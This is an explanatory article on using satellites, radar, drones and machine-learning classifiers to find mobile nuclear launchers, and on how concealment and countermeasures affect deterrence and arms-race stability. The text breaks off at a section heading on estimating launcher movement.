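# The race to track mobile nuclear weapons with AI, and the countermeasures it provokes

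## Why nuclear weapons are kept moving

Nine states possess nuclear weapons, and most of them keep at least part of their arsenal on trucks or in submarines to protect it. An enemy can locate an underground silo years before a war, but a missile on a truck may have left by the time an attack arrives. The United States, China and Russia, the major powers in this competition, are now trying to find and follow mobile weapons with satellites, drones, intercepted communications and machine learning, in which software learns from examples to recognise patterns.

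*The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (Bracken, 2020) describes all three as sharply increasing their investment, though each keeps its plans secret and has different targets. American planners, for instance, look for missiles in North Korea and Iran, while China focuses mainly on tracking ships and aircraft. States whose weapons could be exposed by these methods have reason to hide them better, build more of them or prepare to fire sooner.

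### Deterrence by retaliation

Deterrence by retaliation rests on the expectation that a state will not attack if it believes nuclear retaliation would follow. The threat depends on having weapons left to carry it out. A second strike is nuclear retaliation by a state that has already suffered a nuclear attack. Counterforce is an attack, with nuclear or conventional arms, on an opponent's nuclear weapons rather than its cities. The most ambitious counterforce attack would leave the victim unable to launch a second strike. Survivability is the share of a nuclear force likely to outlast a first strike and remain usable.

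A state with a dependable second strike can manage with a small arsenal. Rose Gottemoeller, a former American arms-control negotiator, cites Britain and France in *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021). Both sized their forces to get through Moscow's missile defences rather than to match Russia's numbers. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in the *World nuclear forces* chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, estimate the stockpiles at 225 warheads for Britain, 290 for France and about 4,400 for Russia.

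Survivability matters for two kinds of stability. Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side in a crisis gains by striking first. It fails when each government fears that it will lose its weapons if it waits, which the strategist Thomas Schelling called "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack". Arms-race stability is the condition in which neither side has reason to enlarge or change its forces in response to the other. The same action can strengthen one kind of stability and weaken the other. For example, a state that doubles its arsenal may make a first strike against it hopeless, which helps in a crisis, but also give its rival a reason to build more weapons.

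### Hardening, concealment and numbers

In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (Belfer Center, 2017), the political scientists Lieber and Press name three ways to protect a nuclear force. Hardening means putting weapons in reinforced silos and bunkers, so that only a very close hit destroys them. Concealment means moving and hiding them. Redundancy means keeping a force so large and varied that no attack destroys all of it.

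Improved accuracy did the most to make hardened silos vulnerable. Accuracy is usually measured by the circular error probable, the radius around the aim point within which half of the warheads should land. Bracken gives the rule of thumb that lethality rises with the square of accuracy, so a missile that lands twice as close is four times as deadly to a hard target. Lieber and Press estimate that one warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and would have had about a 90 per cent chance in 2017. If an attacker sent one such warhead at each of 200 silos, an average of 182 silos would survive at the 1985 figure and 20 at the 2017 figure. These estimates come from unclassified models and have not been tested in practice, but the change is so large that silos would still be vulnerable if the models were moderately wrong.

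Multiple warheads made fixed sites more vulnerable. One missile carrying several warheads that fly to separate targets can threaten missiles in as many as ten silos, as Kristensen and Korda note, and the targeted country's leaders may feel pressure to fire their missiles before they lose them. Russia and the United States have used this reasoning for decades to justify keeping missiles on high alert. Under this posture, called launch on warning, a country fires after its sensors report an attack but before the warheads land. This keeps its missiles from being destroyed in their silos, but its leaders must decide within minutes, based on sensor reports.

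Mobility can relieve that pressure to launch quickly, because a launcher that the enemy cannot find does not have to fire first. Bracken writes that since the 1990s nearly every nuclear state except the United States has come to prefer mobile missiles. He attributes the shift to the fact that fixed sites are vulnerable to precision attack, conventional as well as nuclear, as recent wars had repeatedly shown.

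Geography and tradition strongly influenced whether a state chose trucks or submarines. According to Gottemoeller, Russia and China, as land powers, sought concealment above ground, for example in the Russian taiga, while the United States, Britain and France sought it under the sea. Submarines are harder to find, but trucks are easier to reach with the orders that a second strike requires.

Mobility also has drawbacks, which Bracken listed in an earlier essay for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles*. A silo crew needs only the order to fire. A mobile crew must also know where, when and how to move, and it needs new aiming data after each move, spare parts, and guards with their own vehicles. In most countries the warhead travels separately with another crew to guard against accidental or unauthorised launch. All these people have to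 communicate, mostly by radio, which an enemy can intercept.

### Which states rely on what

The table gives estimates for 2026. "Stockpile" means warheads available for use, including those in storage.

| State | Stockpile | Mobile launchers | Missile submarines | Bombers and other aircraft | Silo launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,700 | none | 14 | 65 | 400 |
| Russia | 4,400 | 198 | 13 | 60 | 126 |
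| China | 620 | 132 intercontinental, 300 intermediate-range | 6 | 20 | 343 |
| France | 290 | none | 4 | 50 | none |
| United Kingdom | 225 | none | 4 | none | none |
| India | 190 | 88* | 3 | 48 | * |
| Pakistan | 170 | 126* | none | 36 | * |
| Israel | 90 | 50* | 5, with cruise missiles | 50 | * |
| North Korea | 60 | more than 150* | none | none listed | * |

*All land-based launchers together.

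Most of these figures come from Kristensen and Korda. The split between mobile and silo-based launchers comes from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) for Russia and the same journal's *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) for China. The American and Russian stockpiles include about 200 and 1,794 warheads for shorter-range weapons, but the other columns in those two rows count only long-range forces. The estimates for the four states with an asterisk do not separate mobile launchers from fixed ones, but Bracken calls mobile systems the "bedrock of deterrence" for the newer nuclear states of Asia and the Middle East. The North Korean number is a rough guess that covers only short- and medium-range types. Israel's submarines may carry nuclear cruise missiles, while the other states' submarines carry ballistic ones.

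China's row in the table needs the most careful reading, because Kristensen and Korda assign a nuclear role to only a third of the 300 intermediate-range launchers, which can also fire conventional warheads, and not every silo holds a missile. The Pentagon reported missiles in about 100 of the new silos, according to the Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*, whereas SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) refers to hundreds by January 2026. Either way, China once depended heavily on mobile launchers but now has more silos than truck-mounted launchers for intercontinental missiles, and analysts disagree about why.

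The table also counts all the weapons each state owns, but far fewer are hidden on an ordinary day. Russian and Chinese mobile launchers spend much of peacetime parked at bases that an enemy can watch. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese land-based missile brigades, 2026* (2026) bases its estimate of 28 launchers for the DF-41, China's largest deployed mobile missile, on the number of garages at their bases. Most Chinese warheads are stored apart from the missiles. Mobility therefore protects these forces mainly after the launchers disperse from their known bases in a crisis. According to Bracken, no country has ever carried out a full dispersal, and doing so has its own dangers.

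Submarines have a similar problem, since some are always in port or under repair. Britain keeps one of its four boats at sea at any given time, with about 40 warheads aboard.

### Detection, identification and tracking

To destroy a launcher that has left its base, an attacker must detect, identify and track it. Detection means noticing an object, perhaps as a bright spot in a radar satellite image. Identification means deciding what the object is, which is difficult because a missile launcher seen from above looks like many other long trucks on the road. Tracking means following the object's position until a weapon arrives.

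People often fail to distinguish detection, identification and tracking, which makes claims about finding mobile missiles hard to judge. A photograph of a launcher shows that it was detected and, if an analyst labelled it correctly, identified, but not that it was tracked. If the launcher drives off during a coverage gap, a period when no sensor observes it, the photograph shows only where it used to be.

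Bracken distinguishes accuracy, or how close a weapon lands, from search, which he measures by the time needed to find the target. Modern guidance may reduce the error to between one and five metres, close enough for a conventional warhead to destroy a mobile missile. That leaves search as the main obstacle. He argues that doubling spending on search during the Cold War would have achieved little, because the sensors of the time had inherent limits. The case for a new era of counterforce depends on such spending achieving more today.

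To destroy a mobile launcher, an attacker must detect it, identify it, track it until the weapon arrives and then hit it successfully. If the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of success at each step, the overall chance is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66 per cent, so about a third of the launchers would survive. To reach 90 per cent overall, the attacker would need a success rate above 97 per cent at every step.

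### How many weapons survive

If a state has *N* weapons and each faces an overall probability *p* that the attacker finds and destroys it, about *N*(1 − *p*) survive on average. To keep an average of 20 survivors, the state needs 20/(1 − *p*) weapons, or 40 at *p* = 0.5, 200 at *p* = 0.9 and 400 at *p* = 0.95.

When *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.55, the hunted state needs about five more weapons, but when it rises from 0.9 to 0.95, the state needs 200 more. Small gains by an already capable hunter can therefore require enormous building programmes, which a major power might afford and a poorer state could not. At *p* = 0.9, about nine of India's 88 land-based launchers would survive. This is only an illustration, because no published figure for *p* against a real dispersed force is based on a test under wartime conditions.

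The number of surviving launchers also depends on how many have dispersed. If 80 of 100 launchers are in garages, where the attacker destroys every one, and 20 are in the field, where *p* is 0.5, ten survive. If all 100 had left their bases, 50 would survive. An attacker who expects dispersal therefore has a reason to strike before it happens, and a defender who expects an attack has a reason to disperse early. This problem exists even without better tracking, which makes the launchers in the field less safe.

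Two forces with the same average number of surviving launchers can have very different chances of losing them all. With 40 launchers and *p* = 0.9, four survive on average. If the attacker's successes and failures are independent, the chance that none survives is only about 1.5 per cent, and few leaders would risk their cities on those odds. But suppose the attacker's success depends on breaking into a single radio network that reveals every launcher's location, and the break-in works nine times in ten. The average is still four survivors, but the chance of none is 90 per cent. A shared weakness of this kind may therefore be worse for a state that relies on concealment than a general improvement in enemy sensors.

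Submarines are an extreme case because *N* is the number of separate targets an enemy must find, and a boat with 16 missiles is only one target. Britain has a single submarine on patrol, so *N* is 1, and its whole second strike outside port depends on keeping *p* close to zero.

The formula also does not specify how many surviving weapons are enough. According to Bracken, an attacker asks whether it can reduce the retaliation to an acceptable level, and governments will differ about what is acceptable. Missile defences complicate the answer further because they would have fewer missiles to stop after a successful first strike.

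### From better tracking to a new arms race

The state tracking the weapons tries to raise *p*. The state that owns them can lower it again with disguise, decoys or more movement. It can also raise *N*, or stop relying on its weapons surviving an attack and prepare to launch on warning. Bracken calls this coevolution, with each side building in response to what it has seen the other build. He expects larger arsenals to be one consequence.

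Arsenals also grow because of ageing weapons, the wish for new capabilities, lobbying and the absence of treaties, according to Kristensen and Korda, though they rank the desire for a secure second strike as perhaps the most important motive. It is also uncertain where the competition leads. In 2021 Gottemoeller thought the major powers, along with Britain and France, might lose the ability to hide their nuclear forces at about the same time, in 20 or 25 years, and that one could argue this shared vulnerability would be stabilising. She also warned that forces that can no longer hide would face the same pressure to fire early that silo-based missile forces face now.

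The claim to examine is therefore that better tracking provokes countermeasures, which provoke better tracking, and that both change the incentives to build nuclear weapons and to strike first with them.

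## Following a missile launcher from space and air

An attacker must keep coverage gaps short to raise *p* against trucks, and no single kind of sensor does this reliably. Cameras need daylight and clear sky. Radar works at night and through cloud, but imaging radar captures moving vehicles poorly and moving-target radar does not show parked ones. Radio receivers can detect only vehicles that are transmitting. Drones must fly close enough to see the roads, and air defences may shoot them down. Each weakness gives a launcher's crew minutes or hours to drive away.

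### Optical satellites

A satellite that photographs the ground usually flies in a low orbit over the poles. One orbit takes about 90 minutes, according to *Resolution Matters* (2023), an article on 38 North, a website that specialises in North Korea. The Earth makes a sixteenth of a turn in that time, so the satellite's next pass crosses the equator about 2,500 kilometres further west. The point directly under the satellite moves at more than 400 kilometres a minute, so the satellite sees each place only briefly. It then takes a long time to return, so frequent looks require many satellites.

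Large numbers of satellites are now affordable. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, compare the French SPOT satellites of the late 1980s with the SkySats of the American company Planet. A SPOT satellite weighed 1,800 kilograms, cost $200 million and had a resolution of 10 metres, and two of them could photograph a given place once a day. A SkySat weighs 110 kilograms, costs less than $5 million and has a resolution of half a metre. In 2024 Planet's 21 SkySats passed over a given place six times a day on average, with plans for 30 passes a day. Thirty evenly spaced passes would still leave 48 minutes between them, in which a launcher could travel 40 kilometres at 50 km/h.

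Planet also had more than 150 shoebox-sized Dove satellites, which photographed the entire Earth every day, but only at four-metre resolution. A launcher 20 metres long would be five pixels long in a Dove image and 40 in a SkySat image. Five pixels might be enough to detect a large vehicle, but hardly enough to identify it.

Night and cloud limit optical tracking more than the number of satellites does. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that optical satellites can observe the ground in about 30 per cent of hours over land, and in far fewer at some places and seasons. They also checked hourly weather records for two submarine bases and two bomber bases in the United States. All four were in daylight and nearly free of cloud at the same time in only 64 of the 8,760 hours of 2021. They conclude that even continuous optical imagery should not seriously threaten a nuclear force, because an attacker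 needs to observe the whole force at once.

Cameras that record many wavelengths can find some vehicles that an ordinary photograph would miss. Inside Science's *Playing Nuclear Chess with North Korea* (2017) gives the example of a truck in a forest, which these cameras can tell apart from the trees because metal and leaves reflect light differently. Thermal cameras also work at night, but thick cloud blocks both kinds of camera.

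### Imaging radar

Imaging radar illuminates the ground with its own radio pulses and records the echoes, which pass through cloud and rain. A sharp picture would normally require an enormous antenna, but the satellite combines echoes from successive points along its path as if one long antenna had received them all.

The operator has to choose between sweeping the radar across a wide strip at low resolution and holding its beam on one spot for a much sharper picture. The sharp mode is good for inspecting a known garage, but searching for a launcher that has left it requires the wide mode, in which one truck looks much like another. Because the picture takes time to build up, a moving vehicle appears smeared or in the wrong place. Steep hills also hide some areas from the beam, and the hunted state can use jammers or radar-absorbing materials.

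Radar satellites have become lighter, cheaper and sharper. Canada's RADARSAT-1, launched in 1995, weighed 2,750 kilograms, cost about $840 million in 2022 prices and had a resolution of eight metres at best. The Finnish company ICEYE builds radar satellites that weigh 85 kilograms, cost $5–10 million each and have a resolution as fine as 0.25 metres. Fetter and Sankaran counted 18 of them in 2024, and at least four other companies had announced similar constellations.

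However, a small radar satellite covers only about a tenth of the area per orbit that Canada's later RADARSAT-2 could cover, and about a hundredth of what American planners once wanted from a military radar satellite. The Cipher Brief's *The Future of Intelligence*, an article in the security trade press, describes the combination of radar and optical satellites as a threat to mobile missiles over wide areas. With both, night and bad weather no longer protect a crew, but the gaps in coverage shrink only if there are enough radars to cover the roads without the cameras.

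### Moving-target radar

Moving-target radar relies on the Doppler effect, the change in frequency of an echo from something that is approaching or receding. An echo from a moving truck differs slightly in frequency from the echoes of the ground around it, and software can separate the two. A parked truck produces no such difference, and a truck driving at right angles to the beam produces almost none because it is neither approaching nor receding.

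A radar satellite's own speed makes it difficult to detect a moving launcher. A satellite in low orbit travels at about 7.5 kilometres a second, while a truck at 50 km/h travels at about 14 metres a second, or 0.2 per cent of that. The radar has to detect the small Doppler shift caused by the truck within the much larger one caused by the satellite. In a test, RADARSAT-2 detected passenger cars moving as slowly as 8 km/h, but one satellite cannot keep following the vehicles it detects.

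One satellite can alternate between moving-target radar and imaging radar. Moving-target radar can follow a launcher while it drives. When the launcher stops, the signal disappears, and imaging radar has to photograph the place before the launcher leaves again or goes under cover. The launcher can be lost or confused with another vehicle each time it stops or starts.

In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office examined what it would take to detect and track mobile launchers from space. Its most capable design, as summarised by Fetter and Sankaran, was a system of 21 large satellites that would have cost $33–46 billion to design and build, and another $33–49 billion to operate for 20 years. In imaging mode, it could have observed a given area at one-metre resolution 20 to 40 per cent of the time. In moving-target mode, under the most optimistic assumptions, it could have observed fairly fast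 vehicles 40 to 67 per cent of the time.

The CBO's response times, which averaged 2.5 to 6.5 minutes in moving-target mode, allow a rough estimate of how long the gaps in coverage would last. If these figures are the average wait from a randomly chosen moment, and all gaps are equally long, each gap lasts twice the average wait divided by the share of time without coverage. A wait of 2.5 minutes with 67 per cent coverage gives gaps of about 15 minutes, and a wait of 6.5 minutes with 40 per cent coverage gives gaps of about 22. By this estimate, a system costing at least $66 billion over its life would still have lost sight of its targets for about 15 minutes or more at a time.

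More satellites would have shortened the gaps. To raise imaging coverage to 75 per cent, the United States would have needed 88 satellites with one-metre resolution or 300 with ten-centimetre resolution, and each additional satellite would have cost about $1 billion. Concern about such costs had already led Congress to cancel an early military programme for near-continuous radar coverage.

Small commercial radars change the calculation. If each surveyed area at a hundredth of the rate of a CBO radar, about 2,100 would match the combined rate of the 21 large ones. At $5–10 million each, they would cost $10.5–21 billion to build. Launching them at the Falcon Heavy rocket's price of $1,500 per kilogram would add less than $300 million. Fetter and Sankaran accept that hundreds or thousands of small radar satellites could observe the Earth's surface persistently. But detecting slow vehicles requires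 large antennas, and adding more satellites with small antennas does not fully compensate. The estimate also leaves out the cost of operating the satellites and processing their data, so it shows only that price may no longer be the obstacle it was in 2007.

### Intercepted radio signals

Radio receivers can locate a launcher that no camera or radar has found, if the launcher or its escort transmits. Several satellites pick up the same signal from different positions and calculate where it came from. Companies already sell this service for tracking ships and monitoring the use of radio frequencies. Fetter and Sankaran think the method might work against mobile nuclear forces if the forces' transmissions are distinctive, in which case the signal would help identify the launcher as well as detect it.

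Intercepting a launcher's radio signals gives its position only at the moment of transmission. If the crew then drives off without transmitting, the coverage gap begins at once, however many receivers are overhead. Crews can also send very short bursts, hop between frequencies, or use buried cables and lasers instead of radio. These precautions are hardest to keep up during a dispersal, when the crews have the most to coordinate.

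### Drones and ground sensors

A drone can circle for hours over or near an area, so its coverage gaps can be much shorter than a satellite's. Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, considers this persistence essential for learning an enemy's routines in peacetime and tracking its forces in a crisis. He also points to unattended ground sensors, which an attacker hides near important sites to pick up vibration, sound or radiation. They can identify a passing vehicle and sometimes its cargo.

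Drones are limited by where they can fly. Fetter and Sankaran note that airborne radars cannot operate over an adversary's territory in peacetime and that air defences threaten them in war. A drone outside the border has to look in at a shallow angle. From an altitude of 18 kilometres, the horizon is about 480 kilometres away, but hills hide much of the ground nearer than that. A 500-metre ridge 200 kilometres from the drone hides roughly 5.6 kilometres of ground behind it. The same ridge hides only about 500 metres from a satellite looking down at 45 degrees.

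Country size matters for the same reason. North Korea has sea on two sides and an American ally to the south, so drones can observe it from several directions without crossing its border. They cannot observe the interior of Russia or China this way. To follow launchers there, an attacker would need satellites, or drones that can survive deep inside defended airspace.

### The geometry of a coverage gap

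A launcher that can drive at speed *v* and has been unseen for time *t* can be anywhere within a circle of radius *vt* around the point where a sensor lost it. The area of that circle is π(*vt*)², so doubling the time quadruples the area. The table assumes a speed of 50 km/h, and its last column gives the length of road the launcher could be on if it could have driven either way along a single road with no junctions.

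| Time unseen | Radius | Area | Single road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 4.2 km | 55 km² | 8 km |
| 15 minutes | 12.5 km | 490 km² | 25 km |
| 30 minutes | 25 km | 1,960 km² | 50 km |
| 60 minutes | 50 km | 7,850 km² | 100 km |

For an attacker, *t* runs from the last usable observation until the weapon lands, not just until a satellite comes over the horizon. In that time, someone has to receive the data, recognise the launcher, approve the attack and send the aiming point to the weapon. In the Inside Science article, Jeffrey Lewis, an American specialist on North Korea's weapons, doubted that the United States could combine so much information reliably and deliver it in time.

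The weapon's flight time also adds to *t*. *Comments on "The New Era of Nuclear Arsenal Vulnerability" by Lieber and Press* (von Hippel, 2017) gives a flight time of about 30 minutes for a missile between Russia and the United States, and about 10 minutes for one fired at Moscow from the North Atlantic. If the last observation is five minutes old and processing and approval take another five, a 10-minute flight brings *t* to 20 minutes and the area to about 870 square kilometres. A 30-minute flight brings *t* to 40 minutes and the area to almost 3,500 square kilometres.

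An attacker could avoid most of this growth by watching the launcher throughout the weapon's flight and correcting the weapon's course. American nuclear weapons generally do not accept such corrections. According to Press, they do not depend on outside signals for guidance, partly because an enemy could interfere with a weapon that does. A conventional missile with a data link could follow a moving truck, and one fired from a drone overhead would arrive quickly, but both require the attacker to keep the launcher in view until impact.

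An attacker who doesn't know the launcher's current position could bombard the whole area where it might be. Suppose, for illustration, that one nuclear warhead destroys any truck within three kilometres. Covering the circle the launcher could have reached would take at least two warheads after five minutes and at least 18 after 15 minutes. The real numbers would be higher, because the areas destroyed would have to overlap to leave no gaps. Conventional warheads wouldn't work for this, because they have to land within metres of the truck.

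An attacker needs fewer warheads if the launcher keeps to roads. A heavy launcher rarely drives at 50 km/h across open country, and a winding road takes it less far from its starting point than the formula assumes. On a single straight road, a launcher could be anywhere along a 25-kilometre stretch after 15 minutes, and five of the hypothetical warheads would cover it. Each junction adds more road to search, so in a dense network the number of warheads needed rises towards the number for the full circle.

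Mountains help both the attacker and the defender. Beyond Parallel, a project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, finds that most North Korean missile bases lie in mountainous terrain, often in narrow valleys with only one way out. An attacker who can watch the mouth of such a valley knows where a launcher must emerge. But the valley walls block radar that views the ground at a low angle, and almost all the bases have underground shelters where crews can keep their launchers until they choose to move them.

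### Lieber and Press on North Korea

*The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) makes the best-known argument that attackers are overcoming these difficulties. The silo estimates in the previous section came from a brief based on this journal article. With North Korea as their test case for mobile missiles, Lieber and Press used geospatial analysis to estimate how much of the country's road network remote sensors could cover. They took the result as evidence that its launchers had become vulnerable to detection and attack.

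Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, called the analysis impressive but thought it could lead readers to overestimate how vulnerable launchers are. He pointed to a footnote in which Lieber and Press concede that the results do not apply directly to much bigger countries such as Russia and China. China has about 80 times North Korea's area, and Russia about 140 times.

Even for North Korea, a coverage figure is only the share of road on which sensors could detect a vehicle, so the analysis is more relevant to detection than to identification or tracking. In their policy brief for the Belfer Center, Lieber and Press themselves wrote that finding concealed forces "remains a major challenge". They argued that it was getting easier, comparing the great trouble that American-led forces had in finding Iraqi missiles in 1991 with the better satellites, drones and ground sensors of 2017.

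The number of targets has grown as well. 38 North's *Is North Korea Pursuing a “Juche-Oriented” Nuclear Triad?* (2026) counts more than 200 launchers for short- and medium-range missiles that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, and an unknown number for cruise missiles. If 200 launchers each drove unseen for 15 minutes at 50 km/h, the circles they could be in would add up to 98,000 square kilometres, about four-fifths of the country. At 18 warheads per circle, the bombardment described above would take 3,600 warheads, nearly the entire American stockpile. Overlapping circles and the road network would reduce that number, but the example shows why an attacker cannot make up for long gaps in tracking with firepower.

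### Whether gaps defeat tracking

Lieber and Press published a shorter version of their argument in the newsletter *Physics and Society* in January 2018, and physicists challenged it. Saperstein replied that submarines would survive whatever happened on land. In a separate letter on sensors, Rachel Carr and Thomas MacDonald, both then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected that Lieber and Press had listed trends that favour the seeker without comparing them with what the hider could do in response. Carr and MacDonald agreed that sensors would improve, but said that electronic warfare and anti-satellite weapons would improve too.

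Lieber and Press agreed in a March 2018 reply that countermeasures could defeat a search, and that rich countries would therefore find it easier than poor ones to protect their forces. But they thought the launcher crews' job had become much harder. A few decades earlier, an enemy had few ways to monitor large areas deep inside another country. Crews now had to time their moves around a growing number of radar satellites and also deal with ground sensors.

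Three years later, the Stanton Foundation's *2021 Nuclear Security Grant Proposal Example*, a research plan the foundation published as a model for applicants, made a more exact objection. It names Lieber and Press as its main target and concerns the timing of moves, which they had also mentioned. Satellites follow predictable orbits, so a launcher's crew can work out when no sensor will be overhead, drive during the gap and hide before the next pass. A gap of tens of minutes allows a move of tens of kilometres.

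Repeated gaps in coverage make the search harder for the attacker. A launcher that moves for 15 minutes in each of four gaps, and hides in between, can end up 50 kilometres from where it began, which makes the possible area 7,850 square kilometres. Empty roads seen on each pass rule out some routes, but the possible area keeps growing until a sensor finds the launcher again. The proposal cites Lieber and Press's own article as finding that 21 radar satellites would leave significant gaps, and suggests that dozens would be needed.

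Launcher crews can get the information they would need to time their movements between satellite passes. *SinpoSatBot Post Mortem*, a post on the weapons analysis blog Arms Control Wonk, describes a project that used public databases to simulate satellite passes over a North Korean site. According to the post, frequent passes by Planet's satellites had made it much harder to hide an entire missile test. A single launcher is easier to hide than a test, but more frequent passes also leave its crew less time to move. Drones pose a different problem because they do not follow a public timetable.

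The attacker also has to track launchers for much longer than a single engagement. It would want to destroy them all at nearly the same moment, but some will be hidden when its leaders decide to strike, so it must have followed the whole force for days or weeks beforehand, day and night and in all weather. If the attacker has a 1 per cent chance of losing a given launcher in any hour and cannot find it again, the chance that it still knows the launcher's position after a week is about 18 per cent. A tracking system therefore has to lose few launchers and quickly find the ones it loses.

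For his 2021 doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*, MacDonald simulated satellite constellations and modelled attacks on a large nuclear power and a lesser one. He found that tracking launchers from space would take 50 or more radar satellites, depending on conditions, and cost a few hundred billion dollars in total. He also found that cheap or existing countermeasures could defeat the system, and concluded that space radar was unlikely to meaningfully endanger mobile missiles. In a 2023 talk, *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, he argued that other scholars underestimate the difficulty because they implicitly assume that crews operate their launchers badly.

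MacDonald's argument depends on crews knowing the satellite schedule, having a hiding place within reach whenever they move, and keeping to the plan in a crisis, when orders may force them to drive or transmit at the wrong time. Lieber and Press's argument is stronger if crews make mistakes, or if drones and ground sensors fill the gaps between satellites. Press stresses these sensors in his 2023 chapter, and they are most useful against a small country with weak air defences.

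The cost estimate is less certain than the geometry. A few hundred billion dollars for a little over 50 satellites is several billion each, while ICEYE's small radar satellites cost $5–10 million each. The comparison is partly unfair because the small radars survey much less ground and have more trouble with slow vehicles. But if constellations of thousands become practical, crews will no longer have gaps of tens of minutes in which to move. Their safety would then depend on jamming, decoys and disguise. The attacker would have to recognise a few hundred launchers among all the trucks in its images, and would need software to do most of this because human analysts could not examine that many images in time.

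## What machine learning adds, and how it is fooled

Satellites and drones can record far more than people can look at. One image of all of North Korea at half-metre resolution would contain about 480 billion pixels. An analyst who examined a square kilometre every ten seconds would need about 330 hours to cover the country, so checking images from 30 passes a day would take about 1,250 analysts working eight-hour shifts. Doing the same for China would take about 100,000 analysts.

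The American military ran into this problem with drone video. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) describes operators searching footage frame by frame for objects that might appear only for a moment. In 2017 the Pentagon launched Project Maven to have software do this first search, initially for operations in Iraq and Syria. According to Fetter and Sankaran, a later American research effort aimed to train programs to search satellite images and other data for signs that North Korea or another adversary was preparing to launch a nuclear missile.

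Lieber and Press estimate that satellites and drones together cover about 97 per cent of North Korea's roads. Loss (2019) points out in *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?* that Lieber and Press assumed the attacker would also recognise every launcher its sensors recorded. Their estimate therefore doesn't address whether software can do that in time against an opponent trying to prevent it.

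### From image to alert

A classifier is a machine-learning program that assigns an image or signal to a category, such as launcher or ordinary truck. Most image classifiers are neural networks, which turn the pixels into a score through many layers of simple arithmetic. Developers train a network by giving it labelled images and adjusting the numbers in its calculations after each error. The network learns whatever patterns separate the labelled launchers from the labelled trucks, without developers having to describe a launcher. These patterns might include the number of axles, but also the type of road that appears in most of the launcher photographs.

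Suppose a satellite photographs a stretch of road and sends the image to the ground. Software fixes the image's coordinates, cuts it into small tiles and marks every object that could be a vehicle. A classifier then scores each vehicle between 0 and 1 for how closely it matches a launcher. Every score above a threshold, say 0.8, produces an alert. The software ranks the alerts by score and other information, such as the distance from a known missile base. An analyst starts at the top of the list, compares each vehicle with older images and data from other sensors, and rejects it or passes it on.

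Lowering the classifier's threshold catches more launchers but also flags more ordinary trucks. An attacker who wants to destroy a whole force needs a low threshold, because any launcher the classifier misses could fire back. The attacker's analysts must then check more flagged vehicles before the launchers move.

Companies already sell parts of this process. In June 2025 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the US government, hired Maxar Intelligence to detect aircraft, ships, ground vehicles and railcars automatically. Taylor (2025), in *AI-powered object detection technology to be provided to NGA by Maxar*, reports that the results are due within hours of each image. That is quick enough to count vehicles at a base, but a launcher could drive 100 kilometres in two hours. Oxford (2026), in *NGA taps Vantor for AI change detection from space*,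 reports that the company, since renamed Vantor, designed the service to monitor hundreds of chosen locations at once. An attacker looking for dispersed launchers would also have to search the roads between those locations.

### Why most alerts are wrong

A classifier can make few mistakes and still produce mostly false alarms, because launchers are rare. Suppose a country has 200 launchers and a million ordinary trucks. A classifier that recognises 95 per cent of launchers flags 190 of them. If it also flags 0.1 per cent of the trucks, it raises 1,000 false alarms. Only 190 of the 1,190 alerts, or 16 per cent, are right.

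The rarer the launchers, the more false alarms there are for each correct alert. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that a program that mistook only 0.01 per cent of other vehicles for launchers could generate about 100 false alarms for every correct alert. Their figure implies one launcher per million vehicles. With 200 launchers per million, the same error rate would give about one false alarm for every two correct alerts.

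Analysts can reject most false alarms, but at two minutes per alert, 100 analysts would need 24 minutes to check all 1,190, long enough for a launcher to drive 20 kilometres. An attacker could skip the checks and strike everything on the list. A major power might have enough weapons for that. Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* reports that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of their 2026 campaign. But most of the strikes would hit ordinary trucks, and the ten launchers the classifier missed would survive.

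A second sensor can remove most of the false alarms if its errors are independent of the first's. In the table, both sensors are assumed to have the error rates given above.

| Rule for raising an alert | Launchers flagged | Launchers missed | False alarms | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor only | 190 | 10 | 1,000 | 16% |
| Both sensors agree, errors independent | about 180 | about 20 | 1 | 99% |
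| Both sensors agree, half the false alarms shared | about 180 | about 20 | about 500 | 26% |
| Either sensor is enough, errors independent | 199 or 200 | 0 or 1 | about 2,000 | 9% |

Requiring two sensors to agree almost eliminates false alarms when their errors are independent, but it doubles the number of missed launchers. Accepting an alert from either sensor finds nearly every launcher, with twice as many false alarms.

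Real sensors often make the same mistakes. A tanker truck with a launcher's length and shape may look like a launcher in both a photograph and a radar image. If half the trucks that fool the first sensor also fool the second, about 500 false alarms remain and only about a quarter of the alerts are correct. Two sensors can also miss the same launcher. Neither a camera nor radar can detect a launcher in a tunnel, so accepting an alert from either sensor does not help to find it.

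### Combining weak clues

Most clues are much weaker than a good image. Data fusion combines them by estimating how much more likely each clue would be if the vehicle were a launcher than if it were an ordinary truck. In the example above, the odds that a random vehicle is a launcher start at 1 to 5,000. An alert is 950 times as likely for a launcher (95 per cent) as for a truck (0.1 per cent). Multiplying the starting odds by 950 gives 0.19 to 1, a probability of 16 per cent, as before.

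Each further clue multiplies the odds again, if it is independent of the others. Suppose a receiver picks up a military radio signal near the vehicle, and such a signal is 20 times as likely near a launcher. The odds rise to 3.8 to 1, a probability of 79 per cent. If the vehicle also came from the direction of a missile base, and this is five times as likely for a launcher, the odds rise to 19 to 1, or 95 per cent.

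However, an ordinary supply truck from the same base might also carry a military radio. The last two clues would then have a common cause, and multiplying them would count the same evidence twice. The computed 95 per cent would be too high, and an operator who saw only that number could not tell. More data feeds help only as far as they add separate evidence.

### Estimating where a launcher will go

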